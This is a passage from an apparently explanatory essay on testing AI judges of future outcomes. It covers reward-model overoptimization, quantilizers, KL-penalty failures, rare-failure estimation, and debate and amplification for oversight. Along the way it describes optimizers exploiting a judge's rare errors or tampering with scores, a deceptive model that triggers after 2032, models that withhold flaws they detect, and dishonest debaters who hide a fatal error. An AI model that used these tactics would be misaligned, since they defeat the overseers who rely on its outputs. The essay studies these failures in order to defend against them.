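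These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They used models from the GPT-3 family, and the gold model was only an imitation of human judgment. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

### How much search the data can support

A judge that has learned from more human comparisons should withstand more searching, but by how much? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer for a simplified model with these ingredients:

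- There is a large pool of possible answers. The true quality of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.
- Each question makes a random fraction *p* of the pool relevant.
- The developer has *M* comparisons, each showing which of two answers is better.
- The search may move at most *K* nats from a source that chooses without any knowledge of quality.

The expected gain is how much better the chosen answer is, on average, than an answer from the source. Aouad and colleagues prove that it is at most

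*σ*√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The part with *K* reflects how slowly the best of *n* normal draws improves as *n* grows. The best draw is roughly *σ*√(2 log *n*) above average, and a search needs about log *n* nats to find it. The part with *M* reflects how many answers the data cover. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a search can do no better than find the best of the relevant answers they cover.

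If *M* = 300,000, the largest number of comparisons in their experiments, and we assume *p* = 0.01, then 2*pM* is 6,000 and log 6,001 is about 8.7. The data can therefore support at most 8.7 nats of search, equivalent to taking the best of roughly 16,000 samples, and the gain is at most 4.2*σ*. Searching harder cannot raise this limit, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 4.3*σ*.

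The data may support much less than that. To show that their limit is close to the best possible, Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons for which the gain grows with log(*p*√(2*M*)) instead. This makes little difference for very large *M*, where it lowers the gain by a factor of at most about √2, but with the numbers above the logarithm is only 2 nats. The value of *p* is also a guess, since it represents how much comparisons for one question help with another, and nobody has measured that for a welfare judge.

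Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its comparisons. The highest gold score reached with any amount of search grew very slowly with *M*. For the smallest judge, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on log *M* explained 99.0%, and one based on *M* itself explained only 57.1%. These results are good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but they barely distinguish the predicted √(log *M*) curve from the log *M* curve, which fitted the smallest judge slightly better when the comparisons were noisy.

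The theorem limits how much a search can gain but not how much harm it can do. A search can easily satisfy it while returning a slightly better city 999 times and a horrifying one the thousandth time, or even while returning horrifying cities every time. The result does give a developer a reason to stop searching at 8.7 nats. If the model is roughly right, searching further increases exposure to the judge's errors without raising the limit on the gain. The developer could forbid searches beyond that point in ordinary use, and testers would then need to cover at least the searches still allowed.

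### Quantilizers

A search can also limit the harm directly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the options in some base distribution by how good they seem and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%. Quantilizers resemble Armstrong's proposal to choose randomly among acceptable worlds, but keep a fixed share of the options instead of everything above a fixed score.

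Under quantilizing, each option in the top fraction *q* becomes 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, and every other option becomes impossible. So whatever harm the options might do, the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of picking from the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the limit is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. Quantilizing is also the best strategy that keeps to such a limit.

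Suppose human planners wrote the base distribution, and one in a million of their cities is secretly terrible. A 0.01-quantilizer that uses the welfare judge's ratings will return a terrible city with probability at most 1 in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows what is wrong with those cities and the judge rates all of them 100.

MIRI also addresses the worry that an AI looking for a good-enough option might build another AI that looks for the best one. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building such an AI is very rare in the base distribution.

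The guarantee depends heavily on that distribution. If ordinary plans are risky but also bring large benefits, a quantilizer may multiply the risks without keeping the benefits. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires two particular choices together, and a quantilizer makes each of them from the top 1%. The combination can then be 10,000 times (100 × 100) as likely as in the base distribution, and with ten choices the limit becomes useless. A quantilizer can avoid this by choosing complete plans, but then someone has to supply a base distribution of complete plans.

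### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often train a model to raise its score while penalizing KL divergence from the original model, hoping that this will keep it from exploiting the judge. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty fails to prevent this when the judge's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

A model can raise its average score by exploiting a huge error very rarely. Suppose a judge's scores have no upper limit, and the chance that it overrates a description by more than *t* points is 1/*t*². A model could behave normally almost all the time but, with probability 100/*t*, produce a description that the judge overrates by more than *t* points. This raises the average score by about 100 points or more, however large *t* is.

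| Size of the error, *t* | How often the model exploits it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.13 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 nats |

As *t* grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in score remains. The developer sees a much higher average score from a model that has hardly changed, and the cities it describes are on average no better than before. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* found heavy tails dangerous for searches that take the highest score, and Kwa and colleagues show that a KL limit does not remove the danger.

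When the errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that this independence seems to fail in practice. It would fail for a welfare judge whose largest errors are about cities where people have lost something important.

They tested two reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Sampling explores the extreme tail poorly, so they also checked it with their text-swapping program. The best text it found had a modest score, which is some further reassurance. But one program's failed attack is weak evidence, and both models are small and old.

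A welfare judge that scores from 0 to 100 is safe from this trick because a rare error cannot add thousands of points to an average, which is why Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded scores. But a search can still return disasters often with bounded scores, as the 32% in the earlier table shows. The companion post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping how much more likely any single action may become, as quantilizers do. This cap works even with heavy tails, and it would have kept the 32% at one in a million.

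### When unlimited competence is the danger

A developer might prefer a judge good enough that the search needs no budget. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell an AI about human preferences before it could safely optimize without limit. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on the outcomes an AI brings about. A welfare judge's rating of a future is one such objective.

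Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold *T* somewhere between two baselines. *Contemporary value* is the best average result an AI can achieve if it knows nothing about the world or people's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained control system falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value* is the average result when an AI knows the world perfectly but optimizes an objective unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world in order to maximize some arbitrary function of its camera images. Marklund and colleagues expect primordial value to be far lower than contemporary value because the AI is competent enough to do harm.

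Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the AI's objective must contain about people's true preferences if its average result is to reach *T*:

(1/*a*) × *D*(*T* ‖ *V* + *s*/2).

*V* is the primordial value, and *s* is the standard deviation of the results behind it. *D*(*x* ‖ *y*) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities *x* and *y*, respectively. Attainability, *a*, is the average chance that a capable AI succeeds when it tries to bring about the outcome it is most likely to be able to bring about. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the AI needs to know about very many good outcomes before it can count on reaching one.

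The theorem assumes that the AI maximizes its objective with full knowledge of the world. It also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, and that what people value is independent of what is attainable.

Suppose *T* is 0.5, *V* + *s*/2 is 0.01, and *a* is one in a billion. The objective must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits about people's preferences. A comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons, thousands of times as many as Aouad and colleagues used. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, far less than the text a language model learns from, so a judge might meet this requirement if that text conveys human values well. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In their example of an AI that maintains software, describing one outcome could take terabytes,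 and the AI might need to know about millions or billions of outcomes.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument. It implies that a judge who learns why the contented city is bad learns nothing about any other city, even one that differs by a single street. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the AI knows that outcomes fall into groups whose members are all equally good. The formula stays the same, except that *a* now applies to groups. They argue that *a* could remain tiny if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But a group as broad as "pleasant towns where people can still form new wishes" would presumably contain something that a capable AI could achieve. With *a* close to 1, the requirement drops to two or three bits. The theorem therefore shows how bad things get if values generalize poorly, but not how well a current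 model generalizes them.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, about an AI with a limit on how far it may move from harmless, uninformed behavior, measured in KL divergence. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of objective and limit lets the AI do better than contemporary value, and so stay above the catastrophe threshold on average. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed strategies sometimes turn out better than others.

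The theorem is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an imperfect judge with a limit on search, but it doesn't specify the limit. The improvement could be tiny, and the theorem allows the objective to be chosen along with the limit. A developer who already has a judge would still have to find a safe limit by testing.

### Tests too simple to fail

A test with an enormous budget can still miss the worst failures if they are impossible in its setting. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. It asks what a model or test environment would need to contain before we could learn anything from it about the arguments for this hypothesis, and takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

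They compare this to a dispute about a rocket. Alice points her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. If Alice's simulation keeps the Moon still, it will show the rocket landing however many times she runs it.

An environment can inform the debate about extreme goals only if it meets several conditions:

- Its designers tried to make it reasonably accurate.
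- Concepts that matter to people, such as happiness or harm, are not basic building blocks with labels that the AI can read.
- The AI can change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- There is at least one way around the restrictions on the AI. It might act through others, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions, or use something its designers did not know about.

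Most simple environments fail several of these. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI may be able to score points by driving in circles, and the boat may crash, but no action in the game can cause human extinction.

Kovarik and colleagues wrote about extinction, but tests of a welfare judge can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer describes each city using a form with twenty entries, one of which records whether residents can form new wishes. An attacker could search every possible form without finding the contented city's trick, which is to hide bad news in a remark about public health, because the form has no place for such a remark. Free text solves that problem, but an attacker who can only submit descriptions still cannot bribe the panel or alter the judge's scores, as an AI acting in the real world might.

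Each condition makes an environment more complicated, so one that meets them all may be too complicated to analyze rigorously. Experiments with real, powerful AI would be more informative, but they could cause the disaster they are meant to study. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, if it exists. They leave open the possibility that researchers could split the problem into parts that can be studied with simpler models. For a welfare judge, one test could check whether it notices hidden bad news, and another whether the optimizer tries to tamper with the scores. Passing each test separately would not show what happens when an optimizer can both hide bad news and tamper with the scores.

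### A stronger optimizer later

Suppose a judge passes every test against searches that choose the best of 10,000 cities, and a much more capable AI later uses the judge to plan for the real world. Whether the test results still apply depends on which aspect of the search the tests limited.

The factor-*n* limit is a mathematical fact, so it also applies to a stronger AI, provided that the operator makes it choose from 10,000 samples. But the limit multiplies the source's failure rate. If the original source wrote a bad city that the judge rates highly once in 100 million times, the risk from the best of 10,000 would be at most 1 in 10,000. A stronger model might write such a city once in 1,000 times, especially if its developer had trained it to write descriptions that people or judges like. Multiplying that rate by 10,000 gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out, because most of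 the searching happened before the samples were counted.

When Gao and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the answers with one five times larger, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, but they tried only two sizes, and neither model could manipulate the judge.

A limit on queries holds only while the operator controls access to the judge. An AI with its own copy of the judge, or with an imitation trained on the judge's past scores, can search privately for as long as it likes and then submit only its best result. A thousand users with 10,000 queries each who share what works are in effect one attacker with 10 million queries. Limits on hours or computation are even less durable, because better tools and methods let later attackers do more with the same amount.

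A developer can make a tested budget last longer by enforcing it. The operator would fix the source of the descriptions along with the judge, count queries across all users, and treat any new source as a reason to test again. The test should also allow more searching than ordinary use does, for instance 1,000,000 samples where the operator permits 10,000. (How many clean results such a test needs is a question about rare failures.)

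Ideally, the attacker in the test would also be more capable than the AI that will later use the judge. A company can arrange this when the judge is meant for its smaller models, but not when it is meant for the most capable model in existence, because no stronger attacker exists. Testers can give a weaker attacker advantages such as more time, access to the judge's internal workings and a list of its past mistakes, but it is hard to know how much of the gap these make up.

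## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A judge that passes a test without a single failure can still fail sometimes. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

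In each trial of a welfare judge, a source writes a description of a city, the judge scores it and a panel checks it. The trial fails if the judge accepts a city that the panel calls bad. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, so a million candidate futures could still contain up to about 1,000 false acceptances.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and a developer who repairs the judge afterwards has to start the count again.

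### 300,000 clean trials

Suppose an operator lets a search choose among 1,000 descriptions of futures and wants at most a 1% chance that it returns a false acceptance. Choosing among *n* descriptions makes any kind of failure at most *n* times as likely, so false acceptances must make up less than 1 in 100,000 of the descriptions the source produces. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 trials without a false acceptance, and people must check every trial. For a search among 10,000 descriptions, it would take about 3 million.

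The panel has to read only the descriptions that the judge accepts, because a city that the judge rejects cannot be a false acceptance. If the judge accepts 2% of the descriptions, that leaves 6,000. The panel can read even fewer if it checks only the top-rated description from each of 300 separate searches, each through 1,000 new descriptions. If none of those 300 is a false acceptance, the result is also a 1% limit. But this limit applies only to searches that return the top-rated description, while the limit of 1 in 100,000 covers every way of picking one description out of 1,000.

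The trials also have to be independent. If a developer produces 300,000 descriptions by rewording descriptions of 300 cities a thousand times each, and the judge's verdict depends mostly on the city, the test provides little more evidence than 300 trials would.

### A new source voids the calculation

An attacker who changes how the descriptions are generated is using a different source with its own failure rate, and the 300,000 trials without a failure put no limit on that rate.

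Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to comply with a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated this likelihood for several small language models. They then had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make the paraphrases more effective. For one request, the most effective paraphrase raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would comply from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a factor of 300 million. The lower figure is far too small to check by direct sampling, but other requests and models also showed shifts of several orders of magnitude.

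*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every test description is set before 2032, no number of trials will reveal the problem.

Developers can reduce the risk by testing on material that resembles real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes having a new model answer recent conversations again and counting the bad answers. Half of the company's predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates it saw after release, though the worst errors were around tenfold. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit would be just low enough for a search among 1,000 futures, but not for one among 10,000. The method also relies on future conversations resembling past ones, and an AI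 that will plan with a welfare judge for the first time has no past searches to replay.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model may pass a trial but still have come close to failing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to predict what will happen with many more queries than they test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a query 999 times and give a dangerous answer the thousandth time. The chance of a dangerous answer is the query's *elicitation probability*. For a welfare judge, it would be the chance that the judge accepts a particular bad city.

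The forecast uses *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the individual draws look like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and proceed as follows:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
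2. They convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, which gives a forecast for the most dangerous of *n* queries.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides log *p* by the same factor. In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 bad cities. The judge accepts the worst 1% of them with a probability of at least 1 in a million, and the worst 0.1% with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. In base 10, log *p* has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is 1.5, and the forecast divides log *p* by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

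| Number of bad cities | Chance that the judge accepts the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

An ordinary test of the 1,000 cities would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with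 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

These are good results for a hundredfold extrapolation, and other experiments extrapolated across up to three orders of magnitude. But most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any dangerous answer. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model.

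Extrapolating from the line also requires the worst failures to continue the trend in the ten highest scores. They may do so for a judge that gives satisfaction slightly too much weight, but not for one that overlooks bad news only in footnotes, if none of the descriptions of the test cities has footnotes.

### Borrowing a worse model

Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of attempts for each query. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by sampling from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity. If the original model would write an answer with probability *P* and the unsafe version writes it with probability *Q*, each harmful answer from the unsafe version counts as *P*/*Q* of an answer, and each harmless one counts as zero. The average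 over all the sampled answers estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a small model with a copy that had lost its tendency to refuse. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests and extrapolated the trend to the original model. The method identified which requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They warn that the trend is only an observed regularity and may not hold elsewhere.

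Testers can also sample more heavily from the questions a model tends to fail, then correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that this method gives standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times.

A developer could apply the first two methods to a welfare judge by using the copy it trained to ignore whether people can form new wishes. This would show how often the real judge makes that mistake, but it could miss mistakes that the copy rarely makes.

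### Splitting a rare event into steps

Wu and Hilton (2024) named the general problem *low probability estimation* in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model and an exact specification of its inputs, the task is to estimate how often its output has some yes-or-no property that is too rare to find by random sampling. They studied small language models, where the rare event was that the model ranked a particular token (a word or part of one) as the most likely to come next.

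Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same benchmark for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. They split the rare event into a series of likelier steps. Their method works on the model's internal state just before it chooses a token, and scores each state by how close the target token is to being the first choice. With round numbers, it goes like this:

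1. Draw 1,000 random states that resemble those the model's inputs produce.
2. Find the score that the best tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Change the copies at random, but undo any change that takes a state below that score.
4. Repeat until the states produce the target token.

The probability of the rare event is the product of the shares of samples that survive each round. If a tenth survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion. The method needs far fewer than a billion samples because each round depends only on an event that happens a tenth of the time.

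Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on models with one, two and four layers. They compared the estimates with results from 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input types. That many inputs produce only about four hits for a 1-in-a-billion event, so the rarest reference values are uncertain by about half. Methods that search for inputs leading to the target token often found none and gave an estimate of zero. A method from Wu and Hilton's study, which recombines parts of different internal states, tended to overestimate. Splitting was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of the states it generates may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

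Splitting also works on large models without access to their internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The score is the length of the answer. The prompts are semi-random strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues stress that their probabilities do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

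A welfare judge already provides a score. A developer could start with 1,000 descriptions of cities where nobody can form new wishes, keep the 100 that the judge rates highest, vary them to make 1,000 more, and repeat. Suppose the best tenth score at least 40 points in the first round, then 55, 66 and 74 in the next three, and 30 of the following 1,000 cities reach the passing score of 80. The estimated chance that the judge passes such a city is then 0.1⁴ × 0.03, or 3 in a million.

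The cities are hard to vary because each variation must remain a bad city and must appear about as often as the source would produce it. An ordinary attacker, which only searches for better-scoring variations, may find the contented city, but its search can't be used to estimate how often the source would produce that city.

### When a low estimate costs more

Suppose the true rate of false acceptances is 1 in 100,000. A developer who estimates it at 1 in a million will think a search among 10,000 futures keeps the risk below 1%, when it could be almost 10%. A developer who estimates it at 1 in 10,000 will allow only 100 futures, which is safe but gives up some of the benefit of searching.

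Parulekar and Liu build this difference into how they grade estimates. If the true probability is *q* and the estimate is *p*, one version of their penalty is close to

log(*p*/*q*) + *q*/*p* − 1.

| Error | Penalty if the estimate is too high | Penalty if it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Hundredfold | 3.6 | 94 |

Adding a small constant prevents an estimate of zero from having an infinite penalty. Another setting penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. Splitting does best or ties for best in that setting, while the older method, which tends to overestimate, does best when underestimates are penalized much more.

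The second kind of penalty seems right for a welfare judge that will approve irreversible plans. It is less clearly right for a judge whose rejections leave existing harms in place, because a high estimate may prevent a useful judge from being deployed.

### Disputed verdicts and unknown futures

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", and welfare judgments are harder to study than the outputs in these experiments. A computer can check without error whether a model chose a particular token, even 4.3 billion times, but a panel makes mistakes. If it wrongly condemns 1 good city in 1,000, it will report about 6 failures among 6,000 accepted cities even when the judge has made none.

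Those false alarms are manageable because deliberating groups can re-examine six cities. Overlooked failures are more serious. If the panel recognizes only a share *s* of the false acceptances, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials becomes 3/(*sn*), so the limit doubles if the panel notices only half of them. For the concealed city, whose description omits the drug in the water, the panel may notice none. In that case *s* is zero and clean trials provide no limit.

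Some cities also divide people almost evenly, and whether they count as failures depends on who is on the panel. The developer can report one failure rate for cities that a majority of the panel calls bad and another for cities that at least 90% call bad. If the first is 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in a million, most of the judge's apparent failures are cities that people disagree about.

Using an AI to label the trials would make millions of them affordable, but the AI would make labelling errors. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this about their study, in which StrongREJECT labelled the answers to harmful requests. In the audit of AI judges under attack, as many as four in five of StrongREJECT's flags may have been false. Angell and colleagues used plain requests, so their labels may be much better. But an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means little if the labelling model wrongly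 flags harmless answers about as often. If the labelling model resembles the welfare judge, it may also miss the same failures, which would make the estimate too low.

The other obstacle is that nobody knows what futures a later AI will propose, and no statistical method can supply that information. All of these estimates depend on where the test inputs come from, so they are most useful for comparing two judges on the same source, or for an operator who can keep the source fixed. A high estimate is also a better guide to other sources than a low one. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 descriptions from a plausible source, the operator has a good reason not to let a search choose among 10,000 of them. An estimate of 1 in a billion would justify such a search only if its descriptions came from the source used in the test.

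## Using AI assistance to extend human judgment

Other AI systems might help people judge futures they cannot judge on their own. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not evaluate unaided. If such a method worked, AI-assisted human verdicts could serve as the reference standard for futures like the sprawling city, where an ordinary panel's verdict means little.

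### A debate about the contented city

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed one of the best-studied methods, called *debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

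Suppose the question is whether the contented city deserves its 96 points. One system, the defender, points to the city's safety and its residents' near-perfect satisfaction. The other, the critic, answers that nobody there can form new wishes, and quotes the public health remark that clinics last treated someone forty years ago for wanting something new. The defender replies that people may already have everything they want. The critic then quotes a sentence from another page saying that every newborn now receives the treatment. A person now has to decide only whether these two sentences mean that residents cannot form new wishes, without reading the rest of the description or weighing safety against freedom.

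That narrow answer settles the debate because the defender never denied that losing this ability makes a city bad. If the defender had denied it, the person would have had to decide that much harder question instead.

For the sprawling city, the critic could name a bad district. If the defender disputes the combined effect of its rules, the two can narrow their disagreement to a single step. But the concealed city's description omits the drug in the water. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. A debate will expose the drug only if one of the systems has evidence of it that a person can check.

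### Critiques and smaller questions

A simpler method is to have one AI system write a *critique*, a list of possible flaws, for a person to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when given critiques. It also found signs that models can detect flaws they leave out of their critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI critics caught more programming errors than paid reviewers did, but also described errors that did not exist. A critic that invents flaws in good cities would increase false rejections.

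In Paul Christiano's *amplification*, a person splits a question into parts, AI systems answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a model to give the combined answers directly and use it to answer the parts of harder questions. But the person has to think of the right parts. Someone who asks about each of a district's rules separately won't learn what forty of them do together. Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage here, because an AI system that is trying to win looks for the revealing question.

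Christiano also wanted to make the overseer harder to mislead, which he called *security amplification*. A person who reads a whole description may come across a passage that manipulates them. In his scheme, each person or AI copy sees only a small piece of the task, in a short message. If every message came from a list of the billion most common ones, testers could in principle check the response to each in advance, which is impossible for free text. The aim is to make misleading inputs rarer. If 1 in a million descriptions misleads the original overseer and 1 in a billion misleads the amplified one, someone searching at random would have to try about a thousand times as many to find one that works.

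Christiano accepted that this loses some abilities, and Wei Dai thought it would lose too much. Translators rely on knowledge they cannot put into words and can use only on whole sentences. Dai suspected that people rely on similar knowledge to understand what others want, so an overseer who sees only fragments would become too literal. The scheme also removes only weaknesses that come from the human overseer, and training a model to imitate the result can add new ones.

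Yudkowsky raised a related objection in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, arguing that good people who each handle one fragment of a harmful calculation can together carry it out without any of them understanding it. Christiano replied that harm comes from particular kinds of optimization, which he hoped to keep out while combining the parts. He thought their underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided up, and that experiments on simple tasks could help settle it.

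### What debate theory proves and assumes

Irving and colleagues asked what debate could achieve if a fast and reliable computer program replaced the human judge. On its own, the program can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If an AI can show it evidence, the program can also confirm answers it could not have found on its own, just as a person can check a finished sudoku more easily than solve one. With two perfect debaters and many rounds, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

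One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below a huge limit. One AI states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent names that half. The two AIs repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the program can test. In the same way, 20 halvings narrow a million districts to one.

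The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly, that the judge makes no mistakes on the final point, and that the question has a definite answer. Irving and colleagues call the proof an analogy. In practice, debate depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say only experiments can show where this is true.

The 2018 result is also unrealistic because an honest debater may need an impossibly long time to compute its arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs debates that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

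Debates that examine only part of the argument have a different weakness. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no solution.

In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits this claim into many smaller ones, each saying that no factor lies in a certain range. A quick test proves that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Both debaters therefore know that one of the smaller claims is false, but neither can find out which, so the honest debater cannot point to the error and loses.

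Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this:

1. The *prover* makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the false one.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
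4. They continue with that claim in the same way until they reach a point that a person can judge.

Suppose a defender splits its case into 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only a thousandth, and the prover gets almost no reward.

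Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins if it can answer the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*. If two thirds of many studies agree that a drug works, the argument from the majority has *ρ* = 4. A dishonest prover loses on average whether or not its argument is stable. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the version of July 2026 corrects by redefining stability.)

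This theorem gives only a weak guarantee for a true claim that depends on every part being sound, such as "none of the million districts prevents people from forming wishes". After *d* rounds of splitting, it guarantees an honest prover an average gain of only 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). Repeatedly halving the million districts until one is left takes 20 rounds with *ρ* = 2 each time, so the guaranteed gain is about 1 in 2 million. To keep a dishonest prover's gain below that, the estimator in the proof needs computation that scales with the square of 2 million, which means trillions of steps. Checking every district individually would take less computation. A better way of splitting the claim might avoid this, but where no stable argument exists, the method rejects good cities along with bad ones.

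The theorem also limits only the average error across the questions the systems debate. If a trained prover is wrong about 1 in 1,000 futures, a search through 10,000 futures may well return one that it got wrong.

### A safety case that leaves values out

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company. It rests on four claims:

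- Training has made the AI good at debate.
- An AI that is good at debate gives mostly correct answers.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the AI is in use.
- The few remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

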